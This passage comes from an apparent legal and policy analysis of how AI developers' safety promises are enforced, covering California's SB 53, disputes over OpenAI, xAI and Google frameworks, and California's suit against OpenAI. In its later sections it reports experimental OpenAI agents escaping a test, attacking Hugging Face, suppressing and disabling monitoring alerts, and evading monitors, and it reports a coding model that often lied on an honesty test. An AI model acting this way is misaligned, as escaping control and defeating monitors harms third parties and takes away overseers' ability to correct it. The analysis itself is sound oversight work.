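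Breton was right that the law still applied to X, but by leaving the code, X escaped its specific promises, which were easier to check. A regulator can quickly check whether a platform works with fact-checkers, but takes much longer to prove that it has done too little about risks to public debate. The same could happen with AI, although the AI Act's duty to test a model is more definite than the duty X faced over disinformation.

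Companies that stayed in the disinformation code could also drop the parts they disliked. In January 2025 Google told the Commission it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments but remain a signatory. The AI code makes this harder because companies sign whole chapters. A developer that no longer wanted outside evaluators would have to give up the entire safety and security chapter, and anyone could see the change once the Commission updated its list.

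## State laws that bind a developer to its own published framework (2025 to 2026)

California's SB 53 is mandatory, unlike the EU's code of practice, which a developer can decline to sign. Since January 2026, the California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its content. California can therefore punish a company like Pellam for skipping a promised test without showing that the promise misled anyone.

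### Who must publish a framework, and what goes in it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. With $5 billion in revenue, Pellam would qualify if it had trained a model above the compute threshold.

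A large developer's framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside assessors;
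- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- responding to serious safety incidents;
- making sure that staff carry out the framework;
- managing risks from models used internally, including models that evade oversight.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. A company that seldom uses outside assessors can say so and still comply.

The framework covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Promises about watermarks or child safety usually fall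 outside the law.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising the risk assessments that its framework called for, their results and the role outsiders played. Pellam would have to either leave its biological-weapons test out of the report, and risk a reader noticing the gap, or invent a result.

### The duty to comply and the ban on false statements

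SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If Pellam's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, skipping the test breaks the law even if Pellam never mentions it again. The state does not have to prove that customers would have cared. The need for that proof gave Pellam its best defence under the FTC's test for deception, and it would have been an obstacle for a consumer group using EU consumer law.

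A separate provision bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are carrying out or complying with their frameworks. Pellam's claim to test every model would probably violate both bans.

The bans do not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A Pellam executive who sincerely believed the test had happened, but never asked, would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The exception covers only statements, so an honest mistake about the test would not excuse Pellam for failing to run it.

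California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large developer that breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. It sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although the first ban on false statements also applies to them.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project or a rival developer can publish evidence of a breach, but neither can sue under this section.

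### Changing the framework and reporting to the state

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Pellam could no longer quietly replace "every model" with a narrower phrase, at least in its framework. But it might change the rule internally, release the untested model the next day, publish the new rule three weeks later, within the deadline, and argue that it had complied with the framework in force. The attorney general could reply that Pellam's duty is to follow the published framework. No court appears to have decided the question.

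Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

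Most categories of critical incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

All these reports are the company's own account. SB 53 creates no routine inspection of test records, so the state would normally need a reason to suspect Pellam before asking for them. The attorney general can then subpoena them. In September, the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the full text for five years, which helps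 investigators a little.

### What lawmakers took out

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations.

The new bill also began with stronger provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

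| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| False or misleading statements | No exemption for good faith | Exempt if reasonable and in good faith |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

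Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, opposed it, and other business groups wanted further amendments.

Dropping the audits reduced the law's chances of catching Pellam the most, because an auditor could have asked for the test records without waiting for a tip-off. The good-faith exemption probably matters less. It makes the ban on false statements weaker than the FTC's rule on deception, which does not require intent, but a developer that broke its framework is still liable for the breach itself.

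### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own rules required.

The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, the table requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. According to the same row's description of the risk, a model that can bypass OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track other dangers.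 Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) called this wording "ambiguous". It said that OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI had no evidence of such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it also said that OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

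OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that its internal experts had confirmed the results of the substitute tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

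The framework's text mostly supports The Midas Project. The phrase about autonomy appears in the risk column, while the safeguards column states the requirement without that condition. Elsewhere, the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. On that reading, OpenAI should have made the argument in a formal safeguards report instead of using it to explain why it did not need one. OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring at the time would not have been adequate for such a report.

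OpenAI's reading has some support too. A second table requires a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That rule would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself to require a report, although the rule might exist to cover biological and other risks. Before the dispute began, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interpreted the cyber rule as The Midas Project did, but qualified that interpretation with "probably".

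The case shows how a developer could violate SB 53's requirement to follow its own framework without violating the law's ban on false statements. If The Midas Project is right, and if the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow at the time, OpenAI violated the first requirement. But it would have a good defence against a charge of making false statements, because it published its interpretation, and its doubts about the wording, on the day of the release.

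California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies, which can write their own plans and change them when necessary.

### July 2026: the "Critical" threshold

The Preparedness Framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In July, several safety experts asked whether the OpenAI models responsible for the Hugging Face hack had reached that level.

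A model reaches it if it can find and develop previously unknown exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets given only a high-level goal.

Johnston told Fortune that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, since the attack might not have used the most serious exploits. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* The company said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

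A hack of one company is weak evidence for the first route, which requires success against many critical systems. The second route fits better, but it depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new, and the framework leaves both decisions to OpenAI.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, says that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level. Soon after the July incident, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might reach that level. It strengthened its safeguards and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet them. That may satisfy the promise to halt if OpenAI had specified its standards before continuing the rest of the work, but the system card does not make clear whether it had.

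The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI had made in February. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now. By September the company had agreed that Astra's cyber capability and autonomy together required safeguards for internal use.

Yet even a clear breach of the promise to halt might not have violated SB 53's duty to comply. In May, OpenAI had published a different document as its framework under that law, and that document does not promise to halt development.

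### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU's code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out three risk tiers for every area except manipulation.

In September The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning risk tiers to any of them. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance and pointed out that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework.

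The new framework does not expressly commit OpenAI to publishing a tier for each model. It says that OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI could have done both privately, but SB 53 separately requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments made under the framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore probably have reported any tiers it assigned. If it assigned none, it needs to explain why doing so was inappropriate or impracticable for three releases in a row.

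For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the omission may have left out little more than a label. Tier 3 for cyberattacks is defined almost identically to "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, so anyone who read that Astra was Critical already knew the substance of the missing result.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control. SB 53 includes a model's escape from control in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the Preparedness Framework has no single category for it. The Astra system card reports many tests of whether the model respects limits and whether OpenAI can monitor it. It also warns that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. This evidence is useful, but readers must work out for themselves which tier applies. OpenAI's best reply is that its framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

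Manipulation is the weakest part of the allegation. OpenAI called its approach to this risk exploratory and set no tiers for it, and manipulation is not among the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53.

The California attorney general has not publicly accepted or rejected any of these allegations. The office did sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, but the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

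### Specific and vague rules at xAI and Google

Outsiders can judge a breach more easily when a framework sets a numerical limit. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on The Midas Project's monitoring. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

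SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the attorney general could have compared the score with the limit and would have had to argue only about the claimed exception for coding models. That would have been much simpler than deciding whether an attack strategy was new.

Google's dispute arose six weeks after the law took effect. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities" or a material improvement in performance. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think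 had already been running on that model.

If Google ran the further evaluations before the update, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. SB 53 also requires a transparency report for a substantially modified model. But the law lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so the developer has some control over when it must report.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

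Critics can object that a law like SB 53 penalises developers for writing strict, precise frameworks, because each specific commitment creates another way to break the law, while phrases like "where appropriate" reduce that risk. A sensible lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise as little as the statute allows, and the public could end up with worse promises than developers made voluntarily.

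OpenAI's two documents allow a direct comparison. The company says that it designed the newer one to meet "baseline legal requirements".

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards | Do not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
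| Second cyber level | Four listed requirements, including safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate" mitigations |
| Outside testing of capabilities | Will work with third parties if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and they are available | "May solicit and obtain" experts' input |
| Harmful manipulation | Not included | Included, as an exploratory category |
| Loss of control | Several related capabilities under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

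The legal document covers more risks, probably because the EU's code requires signatories to address all four risks. But on the risks both documents cover, the legal document commits OpenAI to less. The promises at issue in February and July are in the voluntary column.

Anthropic also divided its promises. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of designating its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, a critic, describes the compliance document as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them, which would match what OpenAI did.

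The objection is therefore right about the documents that companies give to regulators, but less convincing as a claim that the law has made companies promise less overall. OpenAI kept its voluntary framework after publishing the legal one, and it had loosened the voluntary framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's promise to pause was in a policy that it had not designated for SB 53, so the duty to comply is unlikely to be why the company dropped the promise in February 2026.

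Competition explains those changes better. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since finding them could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. The pressure arose while the policy was still voluntary, before any state could fine the company for breaking it.

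SB 53's duty to comply applies only to the designated framework, not to a developer's other voluntary documents, but its first ban on false statements covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic can therefore depart from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the duty to comply, but the ban could apply if it then falsely claimed to have followed the policy's rules on biological weapons. A company that puts its stricter commitments in a separate voluntary document avoids some liability for breaking them but keeps most of its liability for lying about them.

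Lawmakers could close the remaining gap by requiring the legal framework to be at least as strict as any safety policy the company advertises. That might lead companies to withdraw their voluntary policies, as the objection predicts. Gallagher prefers minimum standards written by an independent expert body, modeled on the board that sets American accounting rules. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best ones. Both could be right, since legislators and the companies that have to meet the standards may both be badly placed to write them.

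### What a $1 million penalty can deter

Under Becker's condition, a single $1 million penalty cannot deter Pellam from skipping its test to gain $20 million, even if Pellam is certain to be caught.

The state could allege more than one violation. Skipping the test, publishing a false transparency report and repeating the claim on a website might count as three, for a maximum penalty of $3 million. At a 10% chance of detection, Pellam's expected penalty would be $300,000. Deterring Pellam would take more than 200 violations at the maximum rate. SB 53's penalty section does not say how to count violations, so a court might allow a larger number, for example by counting each day that a false statement stayed online.

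Under the $10 million cap in the earlier version of the bill, the same three violations would have cost Pellam up to $30 million. That would have deterred Pellam if its chance of being caught was above two in three, but even that threshold is far higher than the chance of anyone discovering a secretly skipped test.

The $1 million cap is also small relative to the revenue of the companies the law covers. A developer that only just qualifies as large earns that much in less than a day. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in about half an hour.

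SB 53's penalty can probably make developers publish the documents the law requires. Suppose working out and publishing risk tiers for a model costs $50,000 in staff time. A $1 million penalty makes that worth doing if the chance of being caught is above 5%, and anyone who reads the system card can see that the tiers are missing. The penalty gives developers much less reason to run an expensive test or delay a valuable model when nobody outside the company is likely to find out that they didn't.

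If a court's finding of a breach helped other people to sue, it could cost the developer more than the penalty, but that too depends on someone detecting the breach.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and lets the attorney general sue over false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

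New York's penalties are slightly stronger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed allowed $10 million and $30 million, and would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even the $3 million maximum is far below Pellam's gain. More usefully, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. Officials assigned to read the frameworks should be more likely to notice a missing document, though they would still have trouble detecting a skipped test.

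In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI called for a federal framework based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because Congress would be copying the states.

In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to tighten cybersecurity and to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing their models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that the extra costs could protect established developers from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. Better monitoring could produce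 records for an investigator to request, but it would not raise the $1 million cap.

Congress could also preempt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. SB 53 similarly overrides any city or county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

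In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the White House recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification. Representatives Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) produced a draft Great American AI Act around early June. Congress does not appear to have passed a preemption law by early December, when California was still working out how to apply SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

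For false claims of compliance, what any federal replacement requires matters more than which government enforces it. To preserve what SB 53 added, Congress would have to keep both the duty to follow a published framework and the ban on lying about it, whether it starts from the Obernolte and Trahan draft, the FRONTIER Act bill or OpenAI's blueprint. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing those two rules, Pellam's promise to test every model would be voluntary again, and the FTC would again have to ask whether biological weapons risk mattered to the hospital that bought the billing software.

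## Lawsuits and investigations over misleading safety assurances (2023 to 2026)

Consumer and securities law banned false statements by companies before any legislature wrote a law about AI safety. In 2026, state attorneys general, the FTC and campaigners used these older laws against frontier developers, in several cases after experimental OpenAI systems attacked another company. Some of the cases are about broken assurances, but others would be much the same even if the developers had made no promises.

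### Pledges as ordinary promises

When seven companies made their commitments at the White House in July 2023, American lawyers said the FTC might be able to enforce them. No law had required the companies to promise anything, but no law had required most websites to have privacy policies in the 1990s either. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misleading customers about what it did with their information. GeoCities settled, and the FTC has treated published privacy policies as enforceable promises ever since. By the same logic, a company that promises to test its models and then doesn't is deceiving the public.

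The White House commitments fit this argument less well than a privacy policy does, because companies made them to a government, whereas a privacy policy is written for customers and describes what will happen to their data. A company could argue that it was addressing officials and that no customer took the text as a description of the product. That defence weakens each time the company repeats the promise on its website or in a sales presentation.

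The FTC protects business customers as well as consumers. In 2024 it sued Evolv, which sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, alleging that the company overstated how well the scanners could distinguish weapons from harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. A hospital that bought Pellam's billing software could likewise count as a misled customer, although the EU's consumer directive would exclude it.

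Many of the commitments are also too vague to break. A promise to "prioritise" research on risks to society sets no minimum, so a company could keep it by assigning one researcher to the work. The promise to test systems before release is firmer, since a company that ran no tests would clearly have broken it, but the text didn't specify how long the tests should last.

A promise about the future is also harder to challenge, because it was honest if the company meant it at the time. The FTC's case is easier if the promise stays on the company's website after the breach, because readers will take it as a description of what the company is doing now. A claim such as "We test every model" is even easier to challenge, because it describes a present practice.

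Materiality is the hardest part to prove. Evolv's customers wanted scanners that would protect their own pupils, but Pellam's biological-weapons test does little to protect its customers.

No court has tested these arguments, because the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the White House commitments. Its investigation of OpenAI began before the company made those commitments. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published an FTC demand for records that covered data security and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. No public result appears to have followed. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the agency to check whether investigations begun under President Biden relied on legal theories that unduly burdened AI innovation.

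### Kasky v. Nike

A court may have to decide whether a corporate statement is commercial speech before it decides whether the statement is misleading. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech in political debate, but governments can ban false or misleading commercial speech outright. A developer accused of making false safety claims could therefore argue that it was taking part in a public debate about AI. The leading Californian case on this defence, *Kasky v. Nike*, was about a company's claims to follow its own labour code.

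In the 1990s, journalists and campaigners reported that workers making Nike shoes in Asia were underpaid, exposed to dangerous chemicals and sometimes abused. Nike already required its contractors to accept a code on working conditions. It answered the critics in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors, saying that the workers received lawful wages, were protected from abuse and worked in conditions that met health and safety laws. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, alleging that these statements were false. He did not claim that Nike had harmed him personally, because California law did not then require him to.

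Two lower courts ruled for Nike because they thought its statements belonged to a public debate. In May 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It considered three things:

- **The speaker.** Nike made and sold goods.
- **The audience.** Commercial speech is normally aimed at actual or potential customers, or at people such as reporters who are likely to pass the message on to them. Universities were large buyers of Nike's products.
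- **The content.** Nike was making factual claims about its own operations, in order to protect its sales.

Nike remained free to argue about globalisation, but it had to tell the truth about conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The majority thought this was a fair burden because Nike was well placed to check its facts. A frontier developer is even better placed to know whether it ran a particular test, because it doesn't have to rely on overseas contractors for the information.

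The dissenting judges objected that the ruling put Nike at a disadvantage in the debate over its factories, because Nike could be sued for an error in its reply while its critics could make careless claims with little legal risk. The ruling may also have discouraged disclosure, since Nike cited the case when it withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. An AI developer might likewise respond to such a lawsuit by publishing less about its safety work, which would leave outside trackers with less to check.

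The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the question. Nike settled that September, before any court had ruled on whether its statements were true. It promised $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

*Kasky* would cover the sentence on Pellam's website because Pellam sells software, customers read the page, and the sentence makes a factual claim about Pellam's own tests. A letter to a government committee would be a harder case, unless Pellam expected reporters to repeat it to customers. A blog post arguing that governments should regulate AI would probably be protected, but a sentence in the same post about what Pellam had tested might not be.

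A later California case, *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), helps answer Pellam's argument that customers did not care about the test. Buyers complained about locks marked "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court held that people who had bought them because of the label could sue. The court reasoned that customers may care where and how a company makes a product even if this doesn't affect how it works. By that reasoning, a customer could care whether Pellam had tested its model for biological-weapons risk even if the billing software worked as advertised.

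### Puffery

A company can also argue that its claim was puffery, meaning it was too vague or boastful for anyone to rely on as fact. Courts consider whether evidence could prove the claim false, as it could for "delivered within 30 minutes" but not for "the best pizza in town," which has no agreed measure.

Context can turn puffery into a statement of fact. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the slogan was puffery by itself, but a misleading statement of fact in advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not proved that the claim affected what people bought.

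Many real assurances, such as a claim that monitoring is "robust", fall between a slogan about valuing safety and a definite claim like Pellam's. A court might treat "robust" as boasting but still hold the company to the claim that monitoring exists. If the company had also published the share of its systems it monitored, or how quickly staff reviewed alerts, lawyers would have much less to argue about.

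The puffery defence gives companies a reason to make vague promises, much as SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework does. Customers can protect themselves somewhat by insisting on a specific claim in the contract, but few individual subscribers have the bargaining power to do this.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

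The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it had suitable safeguards. In the complaint's paraphrase, OpenAI claimed to monitor its models robustly, to keep experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and to run them in research environments strong enough to keep a model from escaping. The state calls these statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, tested them without the protections it builds into its public products, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

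OpenAI also "failed to comply with its own internal policies", according to the complaint. If the state can show that OpenAI's staff skipped a required check while the company assured people of constant oversight, the breach would be evidence that the assurance was false and would suggest that someone at the company knew. Breaking an internal rule does not by itself deceive anyone, because the public may never have heard of the rule.

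Bonta brings two kinds of claim. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice counts as fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer relied on the assurances and lost money.

The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. It depends on how dangerous OpenAI's conduct was, so it could succeed even if every assurance was accurate. Misleading promotion can still strengthen a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million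 in 2019. OpenAI can argue, however, that it has already changed how it runs its tests, whereas lead paint stays on walls for decades.

The state counters that the risk continues. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported a further allegation based on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company said it had found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, a claim of constant oversight would have been wrong, and customers could not have found out.

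#### The remedies and OpenAI's answer

California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it remove the alleged danger, impose civil penalties and take away profits from the alleged conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, described the suit as also seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists penalties and court orders instead. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. By contrast, most of the FTC's settlements over false privacy claims let the company simply stop making the claim.

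OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents acting against its instructions or goals. He added that the company had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

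This is a better answer to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim. If every leading developer faces the same problem, OpenAI can argue that it was not unusually careless. But a false assurance would still be false even if rivals had similar difficulties. In the statements Boone and Barmann quote, Pusateri did not address whether OpenAI's earlier descriptions of its monitoring were accurate.

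The two sides also disagree about how fully OpenAI cooperated. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even so, the figure of 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's dealings with his office, and no public tracker could have compelled the company to provide it. But the investigation started late, after the attack had become public.

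These claims are all still allegations. By early December, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone or whether its tests were a public nuisance.

#### The absence of SB 53 from the caption

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, although SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and was in force throughout the events. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 without making it a separate claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law.

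Bonta does not appear to have explained the choice in public. The closest the state came was to say, before the lawsuit, that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law requires a developer to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone.

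That explains why OpenAI may not have had to report the attack, but not why Bonta left out the ban on false statements, which has no injury requirement. But the ban is mainly about catastrophic risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, so OpenAI could argue that its assurances about ordinary cybersecurity testing concerned smaller dangers. OpenAI could also argue that it made those assurances reasonably and in good faith, which is a defence under SB 53 but not under the Unfair Competition Law.

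The older law may also lead to larger total penalties. Its maximum of $2,500 per violation is far below SB 53's $1 million, but a court can count a very large number of violations. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay nearly $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications under this law and a companion law on advertising, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022.

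At a 10% chance of detection, deterring Pellam would take a $200 million loss, which is 80,000 violations at the maximum of $2,500 each. A large consumer business could easily reach that number if a court counted every Californian customer who received the false claim. If the court instead counted one violation because the claim appeared on one web page, Pellam would pay $2,500. How judges count violations would therefore matter more than the size of the penalty for each one.

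### The other cases of 2026

The other suits and inquiries differ in how much they depend on what developers promised.

| Action | Broken promises or false claims | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, 1 June | Marketing of ChatGPT as safe and reliable | Harm to users and the public |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, 3 August | Possible breaches of consumer law, but no particular promise | Testing without reasonable controls |
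| FTC inquiry, from summer 2026 | Possible deception | Possible unfair practices |
| Advocacy groups' suit, 12 November | Little; it relies on the developers' own warnings | The development of frontier AI itself |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November | Assurances about monitoring and containment | Loss of control during tests |

#### Florida and other states

Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable while knowing that it was none of these. The complaint cites OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and advertisements that show people using it to manage a farm or their health without mentioning that it makes mistakes. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and helped people plan murders. The state sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that he approved the conduct.

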